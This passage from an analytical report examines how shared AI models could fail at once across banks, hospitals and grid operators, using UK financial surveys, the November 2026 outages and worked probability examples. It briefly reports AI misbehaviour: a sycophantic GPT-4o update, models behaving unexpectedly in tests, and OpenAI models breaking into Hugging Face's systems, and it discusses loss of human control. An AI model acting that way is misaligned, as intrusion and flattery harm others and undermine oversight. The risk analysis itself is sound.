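The comparison with AI is close, because providers also serve models from large data centres, and a customer's fallback may run in the same region as the model it replaces. Recovery could be similarly slow, because a provider that repairs the original fault in an hour may still need much longer to restore service if every customer's software tries to reconnect at once.

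### When the world changes for every model

Models can also fail together without sharing a supplier or a data centre. Within a few weeks at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, people changed how they worked, spent and borrowed. Models trained on earlier data then had to make predictions about conditions that data did not cover.

In August 2020 the Bank of England surveyed 26 banks that together held about 88 percent of UK bank assets. Around 35 percent, or about nine banks, reported that the pandemic had worsened the performance of their machine-learning models (Bank of England, *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models used by UK banks?*, 2021).

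The likely reason was that unemployment rose and lenders let many borrowers postpone mortgage payments, according to *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science in UK banking* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020). A model that had learned to associate stopped payments with financial trouble could misjudge a customer who had stopped paying with the bank's agreement. Traditional statistical models also needed recalibrating, which suggests that the cause was the pandemic and not a flaw in one supplier's product. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the pandemic was a hard case for almost any model trained on earlier data.

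The survey is limited evidence of harm. Banks reported whether the effect was small or large, but not what it cost them or whether it led to bad decisions about customers. Six insurers also replied, too few to represent their industry, so the results establish a shared problem only within banking. The mechanism is not specific to banks, however. A hospital's model for predicting admissions or a retailer's for predicting sales would also have been trained on data from before the lockdowns.

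General-purpose models may be easier to adapt after a shock than the banks' models, which worked from fixed kinds of data and had to be recalibrated by engineers. A vendor can add new guidance to a language model's instructions, though this helps only if someone has written the guidance and the model follows it. But the risk has grown in another respect, because a shock that hits separate models can encourage firms to share one before the next shock. Bholat and colleagues found that smaller banks used more outside suppliers during the pandemic, and warned of systemic risk if many banks rely on one supplier's model.

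### The outages of November 2026

Separate failures that happen close together can also look like one event. *US security communications network goes down, 'code orange' issued* (The Indian Express) reported seven major outages in the United States between 12 and 17 November 2026. The table gives the stated causes of five of them, mostly from *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026).

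| Organisation | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Email and other office software | A hidden defect in a network fix that the company began installing in the summer |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Radar and communications for air traffic control | A faulty router installation |
| JPMorgan Chase | Payments | A software bug |
| Apple | Music, app store and support services | An internal update |
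| National Security Agency (NSA) | A classified internal network | Systems that did not restart after a security patch |

The FAA's failure had the most visible effects, because the agency stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports the agency's preliminary explanation. A technician in El Dorado, Arkansas, was connecting a router to a fibre-optic line that had a fault he did not know about. He forced the installation through, and a flood of messages spread over a backup copper line into the rest of the network. The flood disrupted 17 of 22 regional centres, at times on both their main and backup lines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide ground stop* (2026).

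L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, blamed an incompatibility between two makes of router. The transportation secretary and Cisco, one of the manufacturers, replied that the two can work together if integrated properly. None of these explanations involves Microsoft, Apple or the banks. The administration said there was "zero" indication of a link between the outages. Three weeks later, The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop* still described them as unrelated.

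The one documented connection to AI is indirect. In October, AI tools helped researchers find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70 percent of websites use, and organisations hurried to install patches. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said this patching caused the NSA's outage.

Faulty patches may also have caused some of the banks' trouble. *"A failure of implementation"* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner who linked faulty patches to the banking outages, and cites a report that bank chiefs had told Congress the same. JPMorgan publicly blamed only a software bug, which may or may not have come from a patch. Banks were under heavy pressure to fix their software. Bank of America had assigned 3,000 of its own staff and hired 1,000 contractors to fix flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed.

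Outages can cluster in this way even when the organisations share no faulty component. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of ten organisations has a 1 percent chance of a serious outage in an ordinary week and a 5 percent chance in a week of hurried patching. The chance that at least two of them fail in the same week rises from about 0.4 percent to 8.6 percent, so a fivefold rise in each organisation's risk makes a cluster about 20 times as likely. AI can therefore make failures coincide even among organisations that do not use it, by forcing them all to make urgent repairs in the same weeks.

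News coverage can also make a cluster of failures look larger than it is. After the Microsoft and FAA failures, journalists were probably more willing to report smaller problems, such as trouble signing in to Marriott's hotel website.

### How a model's errors differ from a crash

Most of these comparisons involve systems that stopped working, so they are a limited guide to models that give wrong answers. A computer crash is obvious and usually repeatable. CrowdStrike's engineers could examine the memory of one crashed machine and find that the sensor had tried to read the 21st entry in a list of 20. A language model's errors vary with the input and may look plausible. Anthropic took about three weeks to begin the investigation that found Claude's faults in 2025, whereas CrowdStrike replaced its file in 78 minutes.

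Because a model's errors vary, they are also less likely to affect everyone at once. The faulty Falcon file crashed any exposed computer soon after it arrived, so emergency services, airlines and hospitals all needed help on the same day. Harm from a model that mishandles one request in a hundred builds up over days or weeks, which puts less strain on emergency teams.

A provider can restore a hosted model for every customer at once, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but that does not correct the work the model has already done. Suppose hospitals use one model to write 100,000 patient summaries a day, and a fault makes it omit something important from 1 percent of them. If nobody notices for three weeks, the hospitals will have 21,000 faulty summaries among 2.1 million.

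Someone then has to find the faulty outputs. CrowdStrike's customers also had to work through their machines one by one, but they could easily tell which machines needed repair. It is harder to spot a summary with something missing. The provider's logs may narrow the search if they record which requests the fault affected, and staff can then correct the files. But staff cannot take back a drug that a patient has already swallowed, and a bank may be unable to recover a payment it has already released.

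## How far critical sectors depend on the same models

CrowdStrike's faulty file did so much damage because of who used the software. The harm from a faulty AI model would likewise depend on which services use it and how quickly they could start working without it. Finance has figures on AI use and suppliers because its regulators ask firms which companies provide their AI.

### What British financial firms report

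The Bank of England and the FCA published their fourth survey of AI in UK financial services on 26 October 2026. Of the 196 firms that took part, 86 percent used AI. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that most of the detailed findings come from the 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire, and that the results describe the participants, not the whole sector.

The table compares the new figures, as given in Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), with those from the previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024).

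| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI that comes from outside suppliers | About 33% of use cases | 39% of systems |
| Three largest model suppliers' share | 44% | 54% |
| Three largest cloud suppliers' share | 73% | 79% |

The comparison is rough because a different set of firms took part and some questions changed. For example, the 2026 figure for model suppliers covers companies that sell access through an API. Generative AI, which includes large language models, made up 56 percent of the systems reported in 2026, while foundation models made up 17 percent of use cases in 2024. The growth is real, but its size is uncertain because the two categories only partly overlap.

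The 54 percent is a share of the supplier relationships that firms listed, not of firms or of the work that models do. A bank that uses a model to draft internal emails may count as much as one that uses it to screen payments.

The three leaders' combined share of 54 percent also doesn't show how much of the market the largest supplier has. If each leader has 18 percent and all other suppliers are tiny, two relationships picked at random involve the same supplier about 10 percent of the time (3 × 0.18²). If one company has nearly all of the 54 percent, the chance is about 29 percent (0.54²). For cloud and computing suppliers, the same calculation gives a chance of between 21 and 62 percent. Two firms that choose different models may therefore still be quite likely to depend on the same cloud company.

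A few large firms also run much of the AI. Ten respondents accounted for 43 percent of the reported systems and 62 percent of those that firms rated highly material. Outside suppliers provided 53 percent of the highly material systems, compared with 39 percent of all systems. A fault at one supplier could therefore matter a great deal to British finance even if it affected only a few firms.

Most of the AI agents in these firms advise people instead of acting for them. Of the firms that answered the full questionnaire, 80 percent had deployed agents, but only 2 percent had agents with broad autonomy. Firms used them for coding, internal productivity and messages to customers. Fewer than 10 percent used, or planned to use, agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or start payments. A wrong answer would usually reach an employee before any money moved, but that helps only if the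 employee can tell it is wrong.

### Why counts of users do not measure dependence

The *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a worldwide survey of financial firms, companies that sell AI to them, and 130 regulatory authorities. Of the financial firms, 63 percent had internal workflows built on another company's foundation model. OpenAI supplied 76 percent of the firms, Google 57 percent, Anthropic 35 percent and the Chinese company DeepSeek 15 percent.

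These shares add up to 183 percent, so the average firm used nearly two of the four suppliers. At least 33 percent of firms must have used both OpenAI and Google (76 + 57 − 100 = 33). Two firms picked at random would both be OpenAI customers about 58 percent of the time (0.76²).

That figure is high, but it measures use and includes firms that would hardly notice losing the model. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) distinguishes whether an AI system is trustworthy from whether a service can continue without it. A bank may use an accurate, well-documented model and still have no rehearsed plan for continuing if the supplier changes or withdraws it. To measure dependence, a survey would have to cover how important each service is and how quickly the firm could replace the model behind it.

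Using two suppliers can either reduce a firm's dependence or add to it. Suppose each supplier is unavailable 1 percent of the time, independently of the other. If either can do all of the firm's work, the firm is left without a working model only 0.01 percent of the time. If one handles customer support and the other checks for fraud, and neither can replace the other, at least one of those tasks is without its model about 2 percent of the time. A survey that only counts suppliers would not distinguish between these two cases.

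The British survey comes closer to measuring dependence in its questions about cloud computing. Firms said many of their cloud relationships were both highly critical and hard to replace, and only a minority had tested an exit plan. Switching to another AI model may be easier than moving a bank's data to another cloud, so these answers do not show how hard a model would be to replace.

Firms also know much less about the AI they buy than about the AI they build. According to Lewis Silkin, 77 percent relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had developed themselves, compared with 24 percent for outside suppliers' systems. A firm without that understanding may not notice when its supplier changes something. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of a panel that advises British regulators said in February 2026 that suppliers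 often change their products at short notice, which could make failures at different firms coincide. Some also expected firms to fail together even when their underlying models differ, because the systems around the models share points of attack. These were professional opinions, and the minutes include no measurements to support them.

Garvey and colleagues also found that 79 percent of the firms they surveyed were at least piloting AI for process automation, 75 percent for software engineering, 74 percent for customer support, 58 percent for fraud detection and 54 percent for credit risk modeling. These figures include older kinds of machine learning, which many firms train for a single purpose. A fault in a general-purpose model would not affect those systems, so combining the 58 percent for fraud detection with OpenAI's 76 percent would not give a sound estimate of how many fraud checks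 depend on OpenAI.

Financial regulators use many of the same suppliers. Of those surveyed, 65 percent had workflows built on external foundation models and 48 percent used OpenAI, while 24 percent used no foundation model. Thirty-one percent were testing or using AI to monitor markets and detect misconduct. If a regulator's tool and a bank's tool run on the same model, the regulator may miss the errors it is supposed to catch. The survey doesn't show how often this happens because it doesn't link tasks to models.

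### Health care, energy, water, transport and government

Neither survey covers health care, energy, water or transport, and the only public bodies in the worldwide survey are financial authorities. The shares from finance can't be assumed to hold in these sectors, because a bank's choice of model for customer support doesn't indicate which model, if any, a water company uses to plan its repairs.

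Some of these organisations use general-purpose models or products that include them. Health service staff in England had Microsoft's Copilot, and analysts at the NSA had Mythos 5. But these examples do not show what share of hospitals or agencies use a given model, or how long they could work without it.

Organisations may not know which AI models they depend on. Thapa and colleagues use the term "shadow AI" for tools that staff use without approval, for example when an engineer pastes an equipment fault into a public chatbot. Purchasing records would not show this use. Vendors may also build a model into a product without making it easy for customers to find out which one. According to Thapa and colleagues, the software inventories that would list such components are immature, and public evidence is uneven across sectors.

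To compare how a hospital and a grid operator depend on AI, researchers would need to know which provider, model version and hosting platform each one uses, what task the model does, who acts on its output, and how long the organisation could manage without it. They would also need to record the date of each answer, since a customer may switch to a new version within days. Without these details, even an accurate count of AI users in every sector could not show how many services one fault would disrupt.

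### What the CSIRO review adds

Thapa and colleagues' review covers power, water, transport, communications, health care and finance together. It synthesises existing work and does not measure failures. The reviewers searched for research papers, government reports and industry documents from January 2015 to January 2026, screened 250 and kept 226. They looked in each document for answers to fifty questions, ten on each of five themes.

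| Theme | Documents with relevant evidence |
|---|---|
| New abilities for attackers and defenders | 157 |
| Ways to compromise data, models and suppliers | 65 |
| Loss of effective human control | 40 |
| Organisations' capacity to respond | 35 |
| Spread of failures between systems | 23 |

A document could count under several themes. Only about a tenth of the documents had relevant evidence on how failures spread between systems, the theme that matters most for simultaneous failure. Thapa and colleagues attribute this to such failures being hard to observe and their cause being hard to confirm. They also warn that the counts reflect how much evidence the literature contains, not how often something goes wrong. Because they chose the themes in advance, they may have favoured evidence that fitted them.

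The review describes several ways AI could spread a failure. In one, an attacker corrupts a forecast of electricity demand, the grid operator schedules the wrong amount of generation, and protective equipment disconnects lines until other systems lose power. In another, AI systems meant to protect neighbouring parts of a network react to each other and make a disturbance worse. Automatic systems can also pass on an error faster than staff can investigate it.

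Thapa and colleagues cite two works on common-mode failure through a compromised shared model but describe no case that disrupted several operators. They conclude more generally that AI "plausibly" creates new connections between systems, and that the evidence remains sparse.

Their electricity-grid scenario mainly illustrates a cascade. After the operator accepts the assistant's unsafe advice, acting on it may change protection settings or assumptions about generation, which puts more strain on neighbouring systems. Recovery slows because it is unclear whether the vendor or the operator is responsible for the response. The cascade starts with one assistant at one company, and it would become a common-mode failure only if the corrupted part, such as a model update, had also reached other operators. The scenario is illustrative and does not include an estimate of how likely it is.

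### One fault in a hospital, a bank and a grid operator

The hospital, bank and grid operator at the start of this account used assistants built on the same model, and an update made the model lose the last pages of long documents. For this fault to cause serious harm in all three organisations at about the same time, five conditions must hold:

- All three use the affected version of the model, on a platform that the fault reaches.
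- Something triggers the fault in all three, even though they give the model different documents.
- The faulty output gets past the people and software that check it.
- No fallback takes over in time.
- The fault lasts long enough to do harm.

OpenAI's share in the worldwide finance survey was 76 percent. Applying that share to hospitals and grid operators is a large assumption, but it can illustrate the condition about sharing. If each organisation chose its suppliers independently, a financial firm, a hospital and a grid operator would all be OpenAI customers 44 percent of the time (0.76³). If only half of OpenAI's customers used its models for the task in question, the figure would fall to about 5 percent (0.38³). The three would also need to be on the same version, and one vendor may adopt a new version at once while another keeps the old one for months.

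Those odds apply to one particular hospital, one bank and one grid operator, but a country has many hospitals. Even if each of 100 hospitals had an independent 5 percent chance of using the affected version, at least one would almost certainly be using it (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 percent). A fault could therefore fairly easily reach at least one organisation in each of several sectors. The affected organisations are much less certain to be large or numerous enough for the public to suffer.

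Different documents make the trigger condition harder to meet for some causes than for others.

| Common cause | Does it reach all three organisations? |
|---|---|
| Outage at the provider or its data centre | Yes, if all three depend on the part that failed |
| Legal order to withdraw the model | Yes, if the order covers all three |
| Update that weakens a general skill, such as reading long documents | Yes, but more often where staff use that skill more |
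| False fact about one subject, such as a drug | Probably only the hospital |
| Hostile text | Only if the attacker gets it into all three systems |
| World event, such as an epidemic | Possibly, but each organisation asks different questions about it |

Outages and withdrawals meet this condition most easily, because they don't depend on what anyone asks the model. A flawed update produces very different numbers of errors in organisations that use the model differently. The next table gives a worked example of the lost pages, using invented numbers.

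| | Hospital | Bank | Grid operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents summarised a day | 1,000 | 2,000 | 20 |
| Share long enough to trigger the fault | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Share of those that lose something vital | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Serious omissions a day | 3 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Omissions a day after checks catch 90% | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.002 |

If the fault lasts three days and the omissions occur independently, the hospital has a 59 percent chance of at least one serious omission that nobody catches. The chance is 45 percent for the bank and 0.6 percent for the grid operator. The chance that all three have at least one is about 0.16 percent, or roughly one in 600. If the fault lasts thirty days, the hospital and the bank almost certainly have several each, and the chance for all three rises to about 6 percent. The joint chance depends mostly on the grid operator, because it gives the model so few documents.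 If it began to use the model for thousands of routine decisions, the risk of joint failure would rise sharply, even with the same model and fault.

A longer fault also spreads the harm over more time, so emergency services would notice a coincidence only if the serious consequences happened to fall within the same few days.

The number of uncaught omissions depends as much on the share that checks catch, assumed here to be 90 percent, as on how long the fault lasts. If a summary omits an allergy, prescribing software with its own allergy list could still raise an alarm. A grid operator might require a second engineer to compare a proposed switching action with the maintenance records. Both checks use information that has not passed through the faulty model. If the organisations instead check with a second AI model that also loses the last pages, it will catch none of these omissions. Ten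 times as many would then go uncaught, so a three-day fault would let through as many as a thirty-day fault would with the original checks.

Fallbacks work only after someone knows they are needed. Shelby points out that silent degradation would not breach a rule limiting downtime, because the service never stops. Thapa and colleagues recommend measuring the whole time from the start of unsafe behaviour until staff have contained it, including the time to confirm an alarm, decide what it means and find someone with the authority to act.

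During an outage there is no output to check, so the consequences depend almost entirely on the fallbacks. Suppose three organisations each have a fallback with a 10 percent chance of failing. If the fallbacks fail independently, all three will fail in one outage in a thousand, but if the only fallback for all three is the same second model, they will all fail in one outage in ten. The outage must also last longer than each organisation can tolerate. A delay that only annoys a clerk summarising payment files could be serious for a control room during a storm.

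Even an uncaught omission causes harm only if someone acts on the document. In this scenario, scattered errors across sectors therefore look much more likely than a simultaneous emergency. The number of documents and the success rate of the checks are invented, so the scenario can't be used to estimate the real probability of either.

### What British authorities have concluded

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, examined AI in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025). According to a summary by Financial Institutions News, the committee warned that common weaknesses in popular models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit. It also warned that firms could take similar positions in financial markets, and that reliance on a few suppliers could turn one company's operational problems into a risk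 for the system.

Parliament's Treasury Committee was more critical in January 2026. After an inquiry of about a year, it concluded that the government, the Bank and the FCA were "not doing enough" about the risks of AI, according to BLG's *The UK Treasury Committee Disagrees With Regulators' Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Maddock-Jones, in *FCA, Treasury and BoE failing to manage AI risks to financial markets*, quotes its warning that the public and the financial system faced "potentially serious harm". The committee listed concentration among AI suppliers as one source of danger, along with cyberattacks and unstable markets.

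Two months later, however, the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) stated that financial firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would pose systemic risk. The Committee added that the risk would probably increase, perhaps rapidly, and asked for more work on AI agents in payments and markets.

The two committees disagreed less than their language suggests, because a system can be fairly safe today and still be badly prepared for greater risk. The Financial Policy Committee was judging the risk at the time, while the MPs were judging whether regulators had prepared for more. The MPs remained impatient, and *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (Bruce, 2026) quotes a complaint that the powers to supervise critical third parties were "sitting unused".

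Some of the committees' evidence came from the same source, a survey of firms by the Bank of England and the FCA. The Bank told the MPs that the survey provided crucial insight into how firms use AI. The latest edition at that time was from 2024, and the 75 percent figure in BLG's account of the MPs' report matches it. Because the committees shared this source, which records what firms say about their own AI, their agreement on how widely firms use it is not independent confirmation.

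The survey published in October 2026 only partly supports the reassuring assessment made in March. Only 2 percent of firms reported agents with broad autonomy, which fits the view that AI had not yet taken over important decisions. But 80 percent of the firms that answered in full already used agents, and three suppliers had come to account for more than half of model relationships. Firms named dependence on critical suppliers as one of the greatest systemic risks from AI.

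Regulators were more concerned about that risk than industry was in Garvey and colleagues' survey. Dependence on critical third parties was among the AI concerns named by 43 percent of regulators, compared with 23 percent of the companies that sell AI. Concentration worried 43 percent of regulators and 28 percent of financial firms. Vendors may know more about their own reliability, but they have a commercial reason to think well of it. Regulators can see how many firms rely on the same supplier, while each firm sees only its own suppliers.

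Later official warnings concerned a somewhat different danger. In July 2026 the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* said that rapid advances in AI had increased the risks to cyber security and operational resilience. By September the Financial Policy Committee was citing incidents in which AI models had behaved unexpectedly during tests, according to LBC's *AI hacking incidents heighten risks to financial security, Bank of England warns*. In the best-known case, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. That case is evidence that AI can attack other organisations' computers, but neither it nor the sharper tone of the warnings is new support for the claim that banks which share a model will make the same mistakes.

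### Severe disruption and permanent catastrophe

A failure in several critical sectors could kill people and cost a great deal without threatening humanity's future. Sienicki and Sienicki make this distinction in their October 2026 study of how AI could cause human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, or a permanent loss of human control over the future. They argue that saying AI could cause severe disruption is a much weaker claim and needs much less evidence.

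In their account, an AI-related hazard leads to a catastrophe for the whole of civilisation only if it causes real damage, the damage spreads widely, and attempts to stop it fail. The catastrophe becomes permanent only if people also fail to preserve or rebuild what they need. Shared models mainly affect the spread of damage, because they can make separate organisations fail together.

In the three-sector scenario, recovery would be difficult but ordinary. The hospital could go back to the full patient records, the bank could trace suspicious payments, engineers could repair the switch, and the provider could restore the older model. Some patients might die, but society would keep the people, knowledge and equipment it needs to recover.

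Recovery could be less certain if organisations also depended on AI to carry it out. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both preventing a disaster and recovering from it. If engineers needed the failed model to restart the power grid, for example, the fault would also delay the repair. The disruption would last longer and do more harm, but it would be permanent only if every other way of restarting the grid, and of meeting people's basic needs without it, also failed.

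People could lose control of AI permanently without a sudden failure, by gradually handing over more decisions and losing the means to take them back. Widespread dependence on AI might contribute to that, but Sienicki and Sienicki stress that handing over decisions is not enough to cause a permanent loss while people can still replace the systems and revise the arrangement. They set out what someone would have to prove but give no probability for any of these outcomes. The adoption figures and outage records for shared models are relevant only to the early steps of their argument.

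## What reduces the risk, and how well that is shown

An organisation can prepare for the failure of a shared model by keeping a second model, controlling when it accepts updates, or practising work without AI. Regulators can supervise the supplier, and insurers can cover some of the losses. Each safeguard works against only some causes of simultaneous failure, and most of the evidence comes from past incidents and theory.

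### A second model

A backup model from another company helps when the main provider has an outage, installs a bad update or has to withdraw its model. It helps less with mistakes both models make, and not at all if both run in the data centre that failed.

Whether overlapping mistakes matter depends on how the organisation uses the backup. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital needs 1,000 patient summaries a day. After a bad update, the main model gets 100 wrong, while the backup would get 50 wrong.

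| | Backup's errors are independent | Backup's errors are correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong summaries if the backup does all the work | 50 | 50 |
| Main model's 100 mistakes that the backup repeats | 5 | 40 |

The overlap matters a great deal if the hospital uses the backup to check the main model's work, but not if the backup replaces the main model completely, as it would in an outage. Choosing between the two models' answers also can't correct a summary that both get wrong, which is the limit Chen proved.

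For outages, the important overlap between two models is in the computing sites they use. If each model is offline 1 percent of the time, or about 88 hours a year, and the outages are independent, both are offline together for about 53 minutes a year. If a tenth of each model's downtime comes from a data centre that serves both, this rises to about nine and a half hours. The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* describes how Form3, a payments company, runs its services on several companies' clouds at once so that payments continue if one cloud fails. Form3 supplied the description, which includes no figures for how well this has worked.

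The incidents of 2025 and 2026 give some idea of which backups would have helped. Nobody compared these backups at the time, so the table is a judgement based on which services kept working.

| Incident | Same model on another platform | Another model from the same provider | Another company's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy, April 2025 | Only if it still had the old version | Probably | Probably |
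| Claude Sonnet 4 misrouting, August 2025 | Mostly | Until other faults began on 25 August | Yes |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5, June 2026 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Outages of 3 September 2026 | Unclear | Mostly not | Not if both were among Claude, ChatGPT and Grok, for up to 93 minutes |

Adding a second model also takes money and effort. After a Claude outage on 2 June 2026, the consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) warned that two models may give different outputs for the same task, so a company has to test its whole system continuously with each one. It suggested that using the same model from another host could avoid some of this work. That option does not help when a model is withdrawn from every platform, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were ten days later.

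Companies can make models easier to swap by putting a layer of software between their own systems and the models. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience* (2026), which summarises British regulators' publications on AI for cyber defence, reports that such layers can reduce early dependence on one vendor. But every request passes through the layer, which can itself fail or be attacked, and if many organisations buy the same one, it becomes another shared component. A second provider also gives attackers another place to look for confidential data. An attacker might also disable the stronger model to push its users onto a weaker one.

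Backups can also fail because too many customers need them at once. If a provider with 50 percent of all customers fails and they all switch to a provider with 30 percent, demand on the second provider rises to about 2.7 times its usual level. A backup may therefore work when one hospital tests it but fail during a nationwide outage.

### Training models that fail on different cases

Developers might be able to train models whose mistakes overlap less. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies how to train several accurate models from one dataset without them all failing on the same case.

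The simplest method is to train several models on separate data. If a model trained on a random dataset has probability q of being wrong on a particular case, then k models trained on separate random datasets of the same size are all wrong on that case with probability qᵏ. If q is 5 percent, the chance that three models are all wrong is 1 in 8,000, but training them takes three times as much data as training one.

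Models trained on the same dataset can fail together because the data is misleading about a case, which leads nearly all of them to make the same mistake. The mistake can also come from random choices made during training, in which case retraining with new random choices may avoid it.

Cohen and colleagues proved that repeated training helps if the method is "pointwise replicable". This means that if a developer keeps the random choices fixed and trains on two different datasets from the same source, the two models disagree on any given case with probability at most ρ. If q is below one half, then for all but a fraction √ρ of datasets, the probability that k models trained with fresh random choices are all wrong is at most

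(2q + √ρ)ᵏ.

Each set of random choices has a usual answer, the one it produces most often across datasets. If that answer is wrong, the set is wrong at least half the time. Since the average error is only q, at most a fraction 2q of the sets have a wrong usual answer. On most datasets, at most a fraction √ρ of the sets depart from their usual answer. On those datasets, each new model is therefore wrong with probability at most 2q + √ρ, and because the random choices are independent, the probabilities multiply.

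With q at 5 percent and ρ at 1 percent, the probability that three models all fail is at most 0.8 percent on at least 90 percent of datasets. The guarantee does not cover the other datasets, and training more models on one of them may not help. Replicable methods also need far more data, by a factor that grows roughly as 1/ρ², which is 10,000 here. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the data unless the developer needs replicability for another reason.

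Splitting a fixed amount of data between models usually makes each one weaker. But Cohen and colleagues cite an earlier result that favours splitting when some rule the training method could learn fits the data perfectly. In that setting, two models trained on separate halves fail together less often, in the worst case, than a single model trained on all the data fails.

No training method can make up for information missing from the data. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a rare condition. A random dataset of 1,000 patients has a 37 percent chance of including none of them, and every model trained on it may then make errors on such patients. Training ten models on the same dataset instead of one doesn't fix this, but collecting 5,000 records cuts the chance of missing the condition entirely to 0.7 percent.

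Sharing a pretrained model can also undo the benefit of separate training. Suppose a pretrained model has a 10 percent chance of a flaw that makes products built on it wrong half the time on a certain kind of case. Without the flaw, the products are wrong on such cases 2 percent of the time. Three products, each built on a different pretrained model, would all fail on the same case 0.03 percent of the time. If they shared one pretrained model, they would all fail 1.25 percent of the time, about 40 times as often. The reason is the same as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory, with the quality of the pretrained model in place of the difficulty of the input.

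The theorems cover only models that choose between two answers, such as whether to approve a loan. Cohen and colleagues leave text generation to future work, so the theorems don't guarantee that two models will omit different things from a patient's summary. They also require q to be below one half, which excludes the cases that a method usually gets wrong, and those cases matter most for joint failure. Finally, the theorems assume that one training procedure produces all the models, but competing developers each use their own.

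### When variety does more harm than good

Spreading customers across two models can increase the damage if the second is less reliable than the first, as it often is. In the earlier ten-sector example, emergency teams could make up for any two failures in a week, and a single shared model that failed in 1 percent of weeks caused an average of 0.08 damaging failures a week. If five sectors move to a second, equally reliable model that fails independently, the average falls to 0.06. But if the second model fails in 2 percent of weeks, the average rises to 0.09.

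Under these assumptions, the switch reduces average damage only if the second model fails less than about 1.7 times as often as the first. But even with the less reliable model, the chance that all ten sectors fail together drops from 1 percent to 0.02 percent. A government that mainly fears losing every sector at once might accept more frequent smaller failures in exchange.

Splitting customers between two models also means that each model gets less testing and fewer fault reports, and pooling these was part of the case for sharing one model. Keeping the weaker model as a standby avoids much of this loss, because customers use it only when the better one fails. But an unused standby gets little testing, so its faults may appear only in an emergency.

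### Staged updates and fixed versions

Providers can limit the damage from a bad update by releasing it to a small share of users first. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty file to 1 percent of customers and waited an hour, it would probably have seen the crashes before sending the file to everyone else.

The benefit of a staged rollout depends on how quickly someone notices the fault. Suppose a provider gives an update to 1 percent of users on the first day, 10 percent on the second and everyone from the third. The table measures exposure in days, where 1 means all users had the fault for one day.

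| Time until the provider withdraws the update | Exposure if released to everyone at once | Exposure if released in stages | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 0.5 | 0.005 | 99% |
| 3 weeks | 21 | 19.1 | 9% |

Releasing an update to a small group first is much better at catching crashes than silent degradation. A small first group can delay detection. If a fault affects one request in 10,000 and the group sends 5,000 requests a day, there is a 61 percent chance that nobody in the group encounters it on the first day. A longer trial helps only if testers check for the kind of fault the update has. OpenAI tried its sycophantic update on a small group, and the results looked good because nobody was measuring sycophancy.

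The first group also has to resemble the rest. A group of casual users might never send the long documents that expose a fault in a hospital's assistant. A provider could include a few organisations from each critical sector in the first group and leave most for later. To do this, it would need to know which users are hospitals or grid operators, and it may not, because such organisations often get the model through a vendor.

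Customers can also stay on a fixed version of a model until they have tested the next one. Organisations then switch at different times, so a flaw in the new weights is less likely to affect them all at once. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (Blier-Wong, 2026) recommends that insurers run the old and new versions on the same inputs before switching.

A service can still change when its model version is fixed. Blier-Wong notes that a provider can change settings, such as how much computing a model uses for reasoning, without changing the version shown to customers. Faults in the systems that run a model, such as those described in Anthropic's postmortems, can also affect it when its version has not changed. In June 2026, members of the Bank of England's AI panel advised testing both the whole system and each part, because the models within it can change independently.

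Both methods also slow down repairs. If researchers discover an input that defeats a model's safeguards, customers on the old version stay exposed until they have tested the new one. Providers therefore have to decide whether a change is more dangerous to release quickly or slowly, and may have to do so before they fully understand it.

### Working without the model

A fallback that uses no AI covers the widest range of causes of failure. It can keep working when the shared model is down, has been withdrawn, or makes a mistake that every model makes, as long as staff notice the problem and the fallback does not need the same data centre.

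Organisations can make a fallback easier by limiting what the model may do, which Thapa and colleagues call "bounded deployment". The model gets only the permissions and connections it needs, a person approves certain actions, and staff have a way to undo what it has done. These measures reduce the damage a failure can do before someone steps in, but they do not make the model less likely to fail.

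People cannot approve everything an AI agent does. If an agent proposes 5,000 actions a day and each takes two minutes to check, checking them all would occupy about 21 full-time staff. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, called it unrealistic to rely on a person to check every action an agent takes, according to CNA's *Financial services AI dangers highlighted by regulator's review*. Organisations could require human approval only for actions that are hard to reverse, such as releasing a large payment or switching off a power line.

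Simpler software can take over some tasks when an AI model fails. Thoughtworks suggests falling back from an AI search to an ordinary keyword search. Blier-Wong suggests that insurers keep a model that uses only their structured records, so they can still estimate losses if the AI that reads text or images fails. Such a model uses less information, but it doesn't share the AI's defects.

Firms often discard the simpler system once the AI works. Shelby gives the example of a bank that retires its rules for spotting suspicious payments after replacing them with an AI model, which leaves it with no fallback if the model fails. Shelby recommends maintaining a set of rules, and calls a fallback "fictional" if it exists on paper but has no trained staff or working equipment.

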